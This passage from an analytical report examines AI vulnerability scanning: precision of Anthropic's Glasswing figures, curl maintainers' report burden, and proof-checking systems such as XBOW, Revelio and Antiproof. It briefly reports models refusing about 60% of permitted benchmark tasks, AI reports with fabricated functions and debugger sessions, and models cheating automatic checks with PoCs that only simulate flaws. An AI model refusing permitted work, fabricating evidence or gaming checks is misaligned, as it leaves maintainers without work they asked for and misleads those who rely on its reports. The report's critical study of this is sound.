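| curl, OSS Scanner | 45 | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%) |

Undecided reports can shift such figures too. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published while curl was still working through its reports from OSS Scanner, counted 6 reports as confirmed, 19 as rejected and 9 as undecided. Precision was then 18% counting all 34 reports, or 24% counting only the 25 with a verdict. Both were higher than the final 11%.

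Many headline figures come with too little detail for even this much analysis. Pesoli and colleagues cite 271 bugs that Mozilla credited to Mythos in a later version of Firefox, 180 of them high-severity, but nobody can calculate precision without knowing how many reports Mozilla rejected. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and considers Mythos's false positive rate better than that of human testers. It gives neither the rate nor Cloudflare's definition of a false positive.

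### What Anthropic's 94.2% covers

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's program for finding flaws in important software, in which partner companies have used Mythos Preview since April 2026. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes the totals on a dashboard. The Decoder, a technology news site, recorded the figures from 22 May, and Anthropic most recently updated them on 2 November:

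| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's true-positive rate, which was 94.2% in November, is the number of confirmed findings divided by the number that outside firms reviewed. The firms try to reproduce each problem, so the rate is much better evidence than the model's own assessment. But the definition is generous. Confirmed findings include duplicates, bugs somebody else had already reported, and bugs the maintainers are unlikely to fix because they fall outside the threat model or affect code that programs rarely reach. In the invented batch above, the rate would be closer to the 86% for real defects than to the 38% for new, distinct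 vulnerabilities.

Anthropic has a practical reason for this choice, since the firms finish their review before the maintainers see the report. A firm can reproduce a crash, but only the maintainers can decide whether to fix it.

The rate also covers only 17% of the candidates. Anthropic hasn't published exactly how it chose them, but it gives priority to findings that look critical or high-severity. As of May, Claude had rated 27% of all candidates critical or high-severity, compared with roughly 92% of those that reviewers had checked. Only about 150 reviewed findings had lower ratings. They were valid about as often as the others, though the reviewers may not have picked them at random either.

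The overall rate of real bugs could be anywhere from 16%, if all 31,590 unreviewed candidates are false, to 99%, if all are real. The November batch from curl offers a small independent check, because almost all of its findings were rated low. In that batch, 91% were real bugs, close to Anthropic's 94.2%, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The published rate may therefore be a fairly good estimate of how many other findings are real bugs, but a very poor estimate of how many would be accepted as vulnerabilities. Curl is only one heavily tested project, so this is weak evidence for either claim. Anthropic could get much better evidence by reviewing just 400 of the remaining candidates, chosen at random, which would estimate the share that are real to within about five percentage points.

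The rate also doesn't describe what maintainers receive. Anthropic had sent them 5,087 findings by November, 3,225 of them (63%) without the firms' review. Anthropic warns that these unreviewed findings may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, as Mozilla did. Anthropic and the firms had not yet reported many confirmed bugs because they lacked the capacity.

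The rise in the rate since the summer is also hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the totals for 26 August as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 confirmed, or 91.4%. By November the number reviewed had risen by 1,368 and the number confirmed by 1,433. New findings alone can't explain this, because each one confirmed also adds one to the number reviewed. Reviewers must have changed at least 65 earlier verdicts from false to valid, or Anthropic must have removed at least 65 rejected findings from the number reviewed. Removing them would raise the rate without any improvement in the search.

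### Withdrawals, duplicates and fixes

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has been the most persistent critic of these figures. In September, its researcher Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Most entries omit details until the maintainers have had time to release a fix. The ledger marked 202 findings as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2 as duplicates. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity argued that having more withdrawals than fixes was hard to reconcile with a true-positive rate above 90%.

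The comparison is weaker than it looks because not every withdrawal is a false report and the ledger undercounts fixes. Anthropic withdraws an entry if the finding turns out to be wrong or already known, but also if someone edits its details, which creates a new entry for the same bug. At the time, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings, a mismatch with the ledger that Garrity also pointed out. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German technology site that runs its own AI bug search, found the same mismatch in November, when the ledger marked 217 findings as fixed and the dashboard listed 629 as patched. The dashboard counts every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report.

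By then, withdrawals in the ledger had risen to 419 and duplicates from 2 to more than 1,650. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, but VulnCheck took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the bugs first while Anthropic waited to report them.

This answers VulnCheck's argument, but duplicates are a different problem. More than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had already sent many of them to maintainers. It has since removed them from its count of reported findings, which is why that total fell between October and November. The true-positive rate still counts duplicates as valid, and Anthropic doesn't state how many of the 6,009 confirmed findings are duplicates, so there could be noticeably fewer distinct bugs.

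Other people sometimes find and fix a bug before it is reported. Garrity found 18 bugs in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Such a report can be correct when the model writes it but useless by the time the maintainer reads it, so a long wait for review can lower precision even though the review itself raises it.

### Exaggerated severity

VulnCheck's criticism of the severity ratings is better supported. Of the findings in September's ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. So the maintainers gave a lower rating to at least 44% of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical.

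The outside firms also lowered many severity ratings. Of the findings rated high or critical that reviewers had confirmed as real by May, the reviewers agreed with that severity for only 69%.

Anthropic's November dashboard is much more favorable to Claude. It compares ratings for 1,868 findings. Claude rated 1,430 of them high or critical, and the firms kept 1,373 of those (96%) in one of those two classes. Better ratings may explain part of this result, but the selection of findings probably matters too. The comparison includes only reviewed findings that are in the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting the serious ones. If a firm lowers a finding's rating, Anthropic is less likely to report it soon, so it may never enter the comparison. Even in this selection, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings and lowered most of the others to high.

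Some of the disagreement comes from the lack of a common standard. Anthropic notes that Claude assigns its rating without knowing each project's rules, and that one maintainer may rate a flaw critical where another would rate it low. Maintainers usually publish a rating only when they issue a security advisory, so the findings with a maintainer's rating may not be typical.

Even a low severity rating can overstate a bug, because it still presents the bug as a vulnerability. Claude rated 44 of curl's 45 findings in November as low, and the maintainers lowered the other from medium to low. They rejected 40 of the findings, which should have had no severity rating.

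## The work that reports create for maintainers

In November, curl's maintainers decided that 40 of 45 claimed vulnerabilities weren't vulnerabilities, but they still had 36 ordinary bugs to fix from the same batch. Precision doesn't measure this work, because a report that takes five minutes to close counts the same as one that takes three days.

### From first reading to release

Suppose a maintainer receives a report about the photo viewer with a picture attached. She builds the version named in the report and opens the picture to see whether the viewer crashes. She then follows the caption's stored length through the code, from the file to the faulty copy, to see whether an earlier check would prevent the crash in normal use. She tries the newest version and some older ones, and considers whether the viewer is meant to withstand this kind of attack. She also searches earlier reports for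 the same missing check. If the report passes these checks, she decides how serious the flaw is, writes a fix and a test, and prepares a release.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's seven-person security team handled vulnerability reports in September 2025. Someone usually replied within an hour, but assessing a report took from hours to several days and often involved several people. For a confirmed flaw, the team worked out what triggers it, wrote a patch, found the change that introduced it and published an advisory listing every affected version. The team also warned the makers of open-source operating systems about a week before the release. Because curl normally releases every eight weeks, even a fix written on the first day could take 56 days to reach users.

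Maintainers can't save time by ignoring minor flaws. Stenberg reports that curl's team has discussed dismissing all low-severity flaws, but the CVE program, which assigns public identifiers to vulnerabilities, has an appeals process. If curl refuses an identifier for a real vulnerability, someone else can issue it.

### Measuring the workload

Six measures cover most of this work. Reports per week is how many reports arrive each week. Hours per report is the total working time spent on a report by everyone involved, including any fix. The confirmed share is the fraction of decided reports that maintainers accept as vulnerabilities. Time to decision is the calendar time from a report's arrival to the decision. The backlog is the number of reports still waiting for a decision, though some projects also count accepted bugs that nobody has fixed. Fixes per maintainer-hour is the number of fixes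 divided by all the hours spent on reports, including rejected ones.

Suppose the photo viewer's maintainers have 40 hours for security and receive 10 reports each week. They finish 8, accept 2 of those as vulnerabilities and fix 4 defects in all.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per report | 40 ÷ 8 | 5 |
| Confirmed share | 2 ÷ 8 | 25% |
| Growth of the backlog | 10 − 8 | 2 reports a week |
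| Time to decision after 20 weeks | 40 waiting ÷ 8 a week | about 5 weeks |
| Fixes per maintainer-hour | 4 ÷ 40 | 0.1 |

These maintainers would keep up with 8 reports a week, but with 10 the wait would grow for as long as reports kept coming at that rate. A filter that removed three reports a week would stop the backlog from growing if each of those reports took five hours to handle. If they were obviously fabricated and took 15 minutes each to dismiss, the filter would save 45 minutes a week and the backlog would still grow.

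Searches can produce findings far faster than people can review them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October, Stenberg (2026) quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours, or most of a working year for one person. Half an hour is low by curl's standards, since Stenberg puts the work at hours to days per issue.

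### Invented reports and the end of curl's bug bounty

curl has unusually good records because its team publishes even the reports it rejects. From the start of its bug bounty in 2019 until October 2024, it received 477 reports, about six a month, according to Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*. The team confirmed 15.4% as vulnerabilities and found that another 19.4% described ordinary bugs. The other 65.3% were neither, so most reports were already useless before AI tools became common.

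By September 2025, three or four reports were arriving each week, and many were what Stenberg calls slop. In his talk, he examines one that attributed the problem to a function that didn't exist. The crash didn't happen either, and the AI had made up the debugger session that supposedly showed it. Stenberg describes the burnout of having to tell people many times a day that a problem isn't real.

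Some of the wrong reports also took a long time to disprove. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 27 December 2025 that the team had received nine reports in one week that month and confirmed one. The longest report was 736 lines.

AI tools were already finding real problems in curl during the same period. In October 2025, the team finished working through 809 potential issues from two companies, ZeroPath and Aisle. According to Stenberg's email of 17 October, the team confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120. The team also had to read and reject nearly 700 others.

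curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. The bounty had by then led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, according to a timeline on coclaw.pages.dev. The team also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, to GitHub, where curl keeps its code. The number of reports fell substantially. Stenberg wasn't sure how much of this came from ending the payments and how much from the move, since both happened at once.

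The curl team returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) lists features that GitHub's private reporting system lacked, such as ways to publish invalid reports or label a report as slop. These gaps matter for measurement because a project can't calculate its slop rate without a record of rejected reports.

### The return of better reports

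Reports soon came back in larger numbers and were much better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The share of reports that were confirmed had returned to about 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's summary, also titled *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Ending the bounty may have discouraged slop, but AI models were also improving, and curl's figures can't separate the two effects.

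Stenberg (2026) reports in *The pressure* that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. In an email of 18 May 2026, he wrote that 18 reports had arrived in one 24-hour period that month, as many as in two months of 2024.

The reports also changed in kind. In November, Stenberg put the average share of reports that described ordinary bugs at about 43% for the year so far. Combining this with the confirmed share from April and a rate of 30 reports a month gives a rough picture of the change:

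| Reports per month | 2019 to 2024 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 13 |
| Neither | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 6 | 30 |

The share of reports that were neither vulnerabilities nor bugs fell from about 65% to 40%, but their number tripled to 12 a month. The number describing a real defect rose ninefold, from 2 a month to 18. The estimate mixes figures from different parts of 2026, and the confirmed share may have risen after April, in which case fewer reports were useless. The 12 are also not necessarily slop. Stenberg mentioned in an email on 11 April 2026 that several reports that month had turned out to be about unclear documentation.

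Better reports take longer to handle, according to Stenberg's talk. If a report cites an invented function, a maintainer can search the code for it and close the report when the function isn't there. A correct account of an odd combination of settings takes more work, because someone has to decide whether any real program would use it. Stenberg describes many recent reports of this kind. The reports are also too long, often hundreds of lines, and rarely include a fix. Once the team has confirmed a problem, fixing it is usually quick.

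The backlog of confirmed vulnerabilities also grew. In late May, 12 were waiting for the next release, and by 12 June there were 18, already a record for curl. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the October release fixed 22. By November, the team had confirmed 81 in 2026. These figures count only confirmed flaws, so they don't reflect the time spent on other reports.

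The confirmed share also depends on what the team counts as a vulnerability. The team has gradually raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities and now treats more unlikely problems as ordinary bugs, so the share can fall even if the reports are as good as before. This may partly explain the 11% for the November batch. Of the 41 real problems in that batch, 11 were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote about it.

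### Pausing and opening the queue

In July, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. The maintainers reviewed features they had put off, improved the documentation and took time off. When the pause ended, Stenberg knew of no harm to users but said it was too early to be sure. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October and had no emergencies. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that the foundation still published 34 vulnerabilities in September, its highest monthly total so far.

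A pause relieves the maintainers but doesn't remove the bugs, so some of the work arrives later. To measure the effect of a pause, a project would have to count the reports that come in afterwards, including duplicates, and check whether the pause delayed work on any serious flaw.

Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public. Only flaws of high or critical severity stay private, and over 90% of submissions in recent years quickly turned out to be less serious than that. Stenberg doesn't expect the change to reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share that work. The drawback is that attackers have slightly longer to use a flaw before users receive the fix.

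### Checking findings before maintainers see them

Microsoft and GitHub tried moving the review work from maintainers to their own staff. They used MDASH, a system that searches code with several AI models. The pilot covered six open-source projects and reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 reports, according to GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026).

A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes a trial in which Microsoft's MAI Cyber model made the first scan and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix before sending a private report. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported problems, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release.

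The manual checking took about two days per project. If one person checked each project, that comes to 12 working days in total, or about an hour per report sent. If all seven researchers worked on every project, it comes to nearly seven hours per report. Both per-report figures include time spent on findings the researchers rejected.

ImageMagick's maintainers said that they normally need 30 minutes to an hour to understand a security report before they can start on a fix, and that reports with a checked solution were much more efficient. Netty's maintainers said that the bottleneck is no longer finding vulnerabilities but the limited time they have to fix them.

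The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show how many fixes the same maintainers would have made from ordinary reports. All six projects had also received money from a GitHub security fund and may have been better prepared than most.

Trail of Bits publishes a similar tally for a larger effort on its page *Issues found*, which lists 2,036 potential bugs reported to 70 projects. Maintainers have merged fixes for 466 of them (23%), and another 213 have a proposed fix. The other 1,357 are labeled "reported + confirmed", but the total includes reports that were closed during triage. The tally therefore doesn't show the size of the backlog, meaning how many of those bugs still need work.

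Mozilla fixed 271 bugs in Firefox 150 that Mythos had identified, about 12 times the 22 vulnerabilities it accepted from Claude Opus 4.6 in February. In his talk, Stenberg also lists sharp increases at other companies last spring: 127 security fixes in Chrome, up from 30, and at least 52 from Apple, up from 20. A large organization like Mozilla can handle this many bugs because it employs engineers to fix them, whereas many open-source projects rely on volunteers. The number of fixes also doesn't show how many hours Mozilla spent on them or what other work it postponed.

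### Too many false reports, or too many true ones

Stenberg now thinks a high volume of good reports is a harder problem than false reports. People who run filters tend to present false reports as the main problem, which was largely right for curl in 2025. Catanzaro, a GNOME desktop developer, mostly agrees with Stenberg. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Catanzaro (2026) argues that AI scanning is essential and that most AI reports are now pretty good, but that enough good reports can still overwhelm volunteers. Even a report with a patch creates work, because someone has to review the patch.

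Catanzaro also finds that reports to GNOME still contain false details. They often exaggerate severity, and some include made-up call stacks, which he describes as not the norm but not uncommon. GNOME's experience may therefore be somewhat worse than curl's, and a small project with no security team could fare even worse.

The rough estimate above suggests that real defects now take up most of the time curl's maintainers spend on reports. With 18 real defects and 12 other reports a month, the others would take more time in total only if each took over 1.5 times as long as a real defect takes to handle and fix. This is unlikely given Stenberg's remark that better reports take longer, but he hasn't published hours by type of report.

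A project could find out where its maintainers' time goes by recording the hours spent on each report along with the verdict. Better filtering should help most if the majority of those hours go to reports that lead to no change. If real bugs take up most of the time, the project needs good patches, more maintainers or a higher threshold for what it treats as urgent.

A company with a large set of findings could test filters and patches directly by dividing the findings at random into three groups. Maintainers would receive the first group unchecked, the second after a person had confirmed each problem, and the third with both confirmation and a tested patch. Comparing fixes per maintainer-hour would show how much each step helps. The company should report its own hours separately so that work it took over from maintainers isn't mistaken for work saved.

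### Whether outside reports still help

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, questions whether maintainers should still give outside reports priority. Valsorda describes an old exchange in which researchers offered rare insight and kept it secret until a fix was ready, while maintainers answered quickly and gave them credit. Now maintainers and attackers can run the same models and get similar results. The hard part is deciding which findings are real, and a stranger can't do much to help with that. Valsorda thinks a model's output contains about as much noise as an inbox of outside reports.

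curl's experience gives the argument some support. Different people often run the same tools on it and report the same bug, as you'd expect if the insight is no longer rare. Secrecy also protects less than it did. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack before a fix is widely available. curl's decision to handle minor flaws in public is partly in line with Valsorda's view.

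But curl is also the best evidence against the argument. Its maintainers already scan the code with the best tools they have, and outsiders still find important flaws. The company Aisle has found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities over the last year or so, more than anyone else. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a computer uploading a file to it. The curl team rated its severity high, a level they had used only twice since 2021. They confirmed the flaw within hours, kept the details private and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

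Valsorda allows for some of this by making an exception for researchers whom the maintainers already trust, and Aisle has worked closely with curl and written dozens of its code changes. Anthropic may also have used a stronger model than curl's team could, though Valsorda expects open models to erase that advantage within one to three months. Even so, a project that ignored outside reports during those months could miss a serious flaw. If Tong's report had arrived during curl's pause in July, it might have waited until August.

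In a fair test, maintainers would run a model available to them, with a stated budget, on a fixed version of their software, and record its findings before opening any outside reports on that version. They could then count the accepted vulnerabilities that only outsiders found, and compare the hours spent per accepted vulnerability from each source. If outsiders added few serious flaws, or each one took far more hours than a flaw from the maintainers' own scan, Valsorda's case would be much stronger.

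The benefit of keeping reports private needs a separate measurement. Maintainers could record how often and how soon a second person independently reports the same flaw before the fix is released. If most serious flaws are reported again within days, attackers have probably had the chance to find them too, and keeping the first report private protects users much less than it used to.

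## Systems that spend tokens to remove false reports

A maintainer may need hours or days to assess a report, while a computer can run a test case in seconds. Many AI search systems therefore spend extra tokens trying to prove that each candidate bug is real, and they submit only those they can prove.

### Evidence that ordinary code can check

XBOW, a company that builds AI agents to test websites for flaws, argued for this approach in 2025. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt started from the problem in the earlier example of 10,000 functions. Vulnerable code is so rare that a model can judge most code correctly and still produce mostly false reports.

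To remove false reports, XBOW asks the agent for evidence and checks it with ordinary code instead of another model. Before a test, XBOW hides a long random string where an attacker shouldn't be able to read it, such as in the server's database. An agent that returns the string must have got past the server's defenses, since it couldn't have guessed the string.

Adding more models doesn't reliably replace such a check. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw that didn't exist. A single practical test disproved the claim. The judge in DeepBinary was much better at rejecting wrong explanations, but it had crash records to compare them with.

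XBOW's agents attacked web applications from Docker Hub, a public collection of packaged software. By the time of the talk, the company had reported 174 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had CVE identifiers, and had about 650 more findings to report. Dolan-Gavitt found that the hardest part to automate was tracking down the maintainers and sending the reports.

The claim of zero false positives holds only if the check has no loopholes. Dolan-Gavitt describes three ways models fooled the check for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. *AnyPoC* (2026), which presents a system for writing PoCs, lists this kind of cheating first among its challenges. *PoC-Gym* (2026) gives similar examples, including PoCs that passed an automatic check by only simulating the flaw.

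### From many candidates to a few reports

Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, used much the same workflow to search operating systems, device firmware and web applications. Their agents study the target, choose which parts and types of flaw to examine, propose vulnerabilities and then test each one. Systems designed to save money also split this work between cheap and expensive tools. Real bugs can get lost at every step:

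| Step | How it can lose a real bug |
|---|---|
| A cheap model or program lists candidates | It never flags the faulty code |
| Filters remove, merge and rank candidates | They misjudge the bug, merge it with a different one or rank it too low |
| A stronger model tries to build a PoC | It runs out of attempts, or refuses |
| A mechanical check runs the PoC | The program won't build, or the flaw has no effect that the check can detect |

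None of these losses lowers precision, so a system can have no false positives and still miss most of the bugs.

### How Revelio works

*REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows this design closely. The system looks for memory errors in C and C++ programs. In their tests, Lu and Chen used only its list of suspected flaws to help other agents, but the full system also tries to prove the flaws are real.

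A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads every source file except test code. A simple program first divides each file into functions and notes which inputs the code doesn't seem to check. The model then summarizes the file and goes through it several more times, checking how its features interact, looking for possible memory errors and unchecked inputs, and examining each function separately.

Revelio then removes candidates that don't concern memory errors or that an outside attacker couldn't trigger. It merges candidates that a model judges to have the same cause. A model also rereads the code to look for reasons a flaw couldn't occur. In the photo viewer, this step should remove the candidate if another part of the viewer already rejects long captions. Revelio ranks the remaining candidates by severity, the model's confidence and whether a test harness can reach the code.

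A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tests the top-ranked candidates one at a time. It reads the test harness, writes a short script that produces an input file, and runs the file in a sanitizer build. If the file doesn't cause a crash, the model uses the output to revise it, for up to five attempts. Revelio then runs the final file again in a fresh process, so that a misread log or an old crash doesn't count as a finding. Another agent writes the report only after this second run.

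### Nineteen vulnerabilities for $300

Hou and colleagues ran Revelio on seven randomly chosen projects that OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing for five to eight years. It took about an hour per project and found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities for a total of $300. The median project used 14.6 million input tokens and 1.3 million output tokens.

Revelio spent 72% of its money on building PoCs, even though it tried to build them only for candidates that survived the filters. On average, it spent $12 per project on proposing and filtering candidates and $31 on confirming them. Haiku wrote 11 times as many tokens as Sonnet, but Sonnet read almost twice as many as Haiku and costs three times as much per token.

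Hou and colleagues may have paid more than necessary, because this search seems to have missed the caching discount. They state that they used caching wherever it was available, but the cost of each project almost exactly matches what its tokens would cost at full price. A million tokens cost $2.61 in this search but only about $0.47 in their benchmark tests.

Revelio's false-positive rate was zero partly because it reports only crashes that a sanitizer confirms. A confirmed crash is a real defect, but people still had to decide which defects were vulnerabilities. The system also found 16 bugs in which a program tries to use an empty memory address. Hou and colleagues reported these as ordinary bugs because such bugs rarely affect security seriously. They left out memory leaks and other minor failures. Maintainers fixed 10 of the 19 vulnerabilities within about two weeks. The other nine were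 in three projects whose maintainers hadn't responded.

### Revelio against general coding agents

Hou and colleagues also compared Revelio with three general coding agents on 100 CyberGym projects, each with one known vulnerability. They told every system which file contained the vulnerability, because searching whole projects would have cost too much. The total costs below are the published cost per vulnerability multiplied by the number found.

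| System | Claims | Confirmed | False-positive rate | Known bugs found | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio | 175 | 175 | 0% | 69 | $1,593 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 107 | 55 | 49% | 53 | $891 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 97 | 39 | 60% | 39 | $349 |
| Sorcar with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 31 | 28% | 31 | $194 |

The false-positive rate here is the share of claims that failed the final check, including those where the flaw was real but the PoC was faulty. Revelio runs essentially the same check before it reports anything, so its rate was almost bound to be zero. A short script that discarded every claim with a failing PoC would also bring the other agents' false positives to zero, while keeping their 55, 39 and 31 confirmed bugs.

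Revelio's advantage is that it found more bugs, but it also spent much more, nearly twice as much as Claude Code and eight times as much as Sorcar. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many bugs the other agents would have found with the same money. Each confirmed bug cost $9.10 with Revelio, $16.20 with Claude Code, $8.96 with Codex and $6.27 with Sorcar.

Most of the gap comes from bugs that weren't on the benchmark's list. Revelio found 106 of these, while the other three agents found two in total, even though they were told to find every memory error. On the known bugs, Revelio's lead over Claude Code was much smaller, at 69 to 53. Claude Code was also at a disadvantage because Opus 4.7 refused about 60% of the tasks, so Hou and colleagues had to repeat those with Opus 4.6.

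The 69% recall may not carry over to a whole program. Hou and colleagues argue that a full scan would find the same known bugs, since Revelio examines each file separately. But in a full scan, candidates from other files could use up some of the confirmation budget. Hou and colleagues also chose the settings for all four systems using ten of the 100 projects. A separate test on ten vulnerabilities disclosed after the models' release eases the concern that the models had memorized the bugs. Revelio found nine of them, Claude Code seven, Codex six and Sorcar two.

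### Real bugs that the filters lose

Hou and colleagues varied Revelio's settings on the ten projects they had used for tuning. By default, Revelio tries to prove the top five candidates, with five attempts at each.

| Setting | Bugs found | Known bugs found, out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 17 | 9 | $109 |
| Only the top candidate | 6 | 6 | $72 |
| The top ten candidates | 16 | 8 | $211 |
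| One attempt per candidate | 10 | 6 | $102 |
| Ten attempts per candidate | 13 | 9 | $143 |
| Haiku in both stages | 3 | 3 | $56 |
| Sonnet in both stages | 14 | 8 | $118 |

When Haiku also had to build the PoCs, the number of known bugs found fell from nine to three. The first stage was the same in both cases, so this cheaper, weaker model had probably suggested at least six real bugs that it then couldn't prove.

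The system found fewer bugs when allowed ten attempts than when allowed five. Extra attempts can't lose a bug that the first five would have proved, so some of these differences must be due to chance. The default may therefore be only slightly better than similar settings, or no better.

A proof can also fail for reasons unrelated to the bug. The system in *VulnAgent-R2* (Meng, Wu and Wang, 2026), which used an older and smaller model, couldn't reach a verdict in 25.8% of the cases it tried to verify, most often because build settings or dependencies were missing. Meng and colleagues count these cases as inconclusive, but a system that reports only proven bugs would drop them all.

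They also tested a stricter certainty threshold for reporting vulnerabilities. On a set of functions of which 3% were vulnerable, it raised precision from 40% to 56% but lowered recall from 37% to 21%.

A more cautious filter removes a candidate only if it can show that the candidate isn't a bug. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tests one on 200 warnings, 40 of them confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, the filter removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and kept all 40 bugs, which raised precision from 20% to about 41%. Someone would still have to read the other 58 false alarms, so maintainers with little time are better served by a filter that requires proof of each bug. The cautious filter suits projects where missing a bug would be worse than the extra reading.

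### A scan of 50 projects with Antiproof

*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) uses even fewer tokens for the first search and requires a stronger final proof. Models wrote 32 detectors, programs that look for suspicious patterns in code, and revised them using known vulnerabilities, trying above all to miss none of those vulnerabilities. The finished detectors run as ordinary software, so listing the candidates in a new project takes no tokens.

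Each candidate must then pass two tests. First, a PoC must crash a specially prepared copy of the program by triggering a sanitizer or a check added for that flaw. A second proof must show that an attacker gains something on a realistic installation, such as the ability to run commands, read files or bypass a login. For example, to test whether an attacker can read files, Antiproof stores a random secret in a file and accepts the proof only if it returns the secret. XBOW's hidden strings work the same way.

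Shakevsky and colleagues scanned 50 widely used projects with 136 million lines of code in all. These are the totals and some of the larger results:

| Project | Candidates | PoCs that triggered a flaw | Accepted proofs of exploitability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 4,118 | 190 | 65 | $612 |
| FreeBSD | 3,828 | 180 | 3 | $460 |
| MariaDB | 1,069 | 100 | 63 | $141 |
| vLLM | 251 | 56 | 49 | $62 |
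| All 50 projects | 17,574 | 1,212 | 510 | $2,828 |

Only 2.9% of the candidates ended in an accepted proof, and each proof cost about $5.55 on average. Shakevsky and colleagues had time to select only 100 findings for manual review, and they don't report how many of those were real vulnerabilities. By the time of the paper, they had received 12 CVE identifiers. They had also found three vulnerabilities before anyone else's reports of them became public, which is good evidence that the system can find unknown flaws.

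In vLLM, a program for running language models, 49 of the 56 triggered flaws passed the last test, but in FreeBSD only 3 of 180 did. The other 177 may be harmless, the model may have failed to build a working attack, or the test installation may have differed from a real one. Shakevsky and colleagues note that a rejected proof doesn't show that an attack is impossible. FreeBSD's maintainers would probably want to fix many of these flaws anyway.

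Antiproof also detected 64 of 66 known vulnerabilities, while Codex and Claude Code averaged 37 to 39 with a simple prompt and 30 minutes per target. The paper doesn't clearly separate the vulnerabilities used to develop the detectors from those used to test them, so Antiproof could detect a smaller share of unfamiliar flaws.

### The claim of a 33-fold saving

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD with Mythos cost about $20,000. Antiproof's scan cost $612, which Shakevsky and colleagues describe as 33 times cheaper. The ratio is correct, but the two searches didn't start with the same knowledge.

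Antiproof's developers write that their system "reproduces" the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw for $0.46 and a FreeBSD flaw, also found by Mythos, for $1.73. Mythos had to find the OpenBSD flaw without knowing that it existed, whereas Antiproof's developers were working after Anthropic had published it. They had also studied more than 400 CVE reports from the projects in their evaluation to learn common patterns. The paper doesn't state whether these reports included the two Mythos flaws. If they did, the developers could have adjusted the detectors until they found both flaws.

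The $612 also excludes the cost of building the detectors, although many scans can share that cost. More importantly, the comparison doesn't account for what each search found. Shakevsky and colleagues don't report how many of the 65 accepted proofs for OpenBSD are distinct flaws that its maintainers accept, or how many of Mythos's other OpenBSD findings Antiproof missed.

Antiproof may well cost much less to run, because its first step needs no model. To measure the saving, someone would have to finalize the detectors in advance, run both systems on the same new version of OpenBSD, and count the vulnerabilities that the maintainers accept from each.

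### Bugs that a direct search misses

The first suspicion can also come from symbolic execution instead of a model or a known pattern. Symbolic execution runs a program with unknowns in place of actual inputs and solves for the values that would break a stated condition. CrossHair does this for Python programs, but someone has to write the conditions and describe how the program's database behaves.

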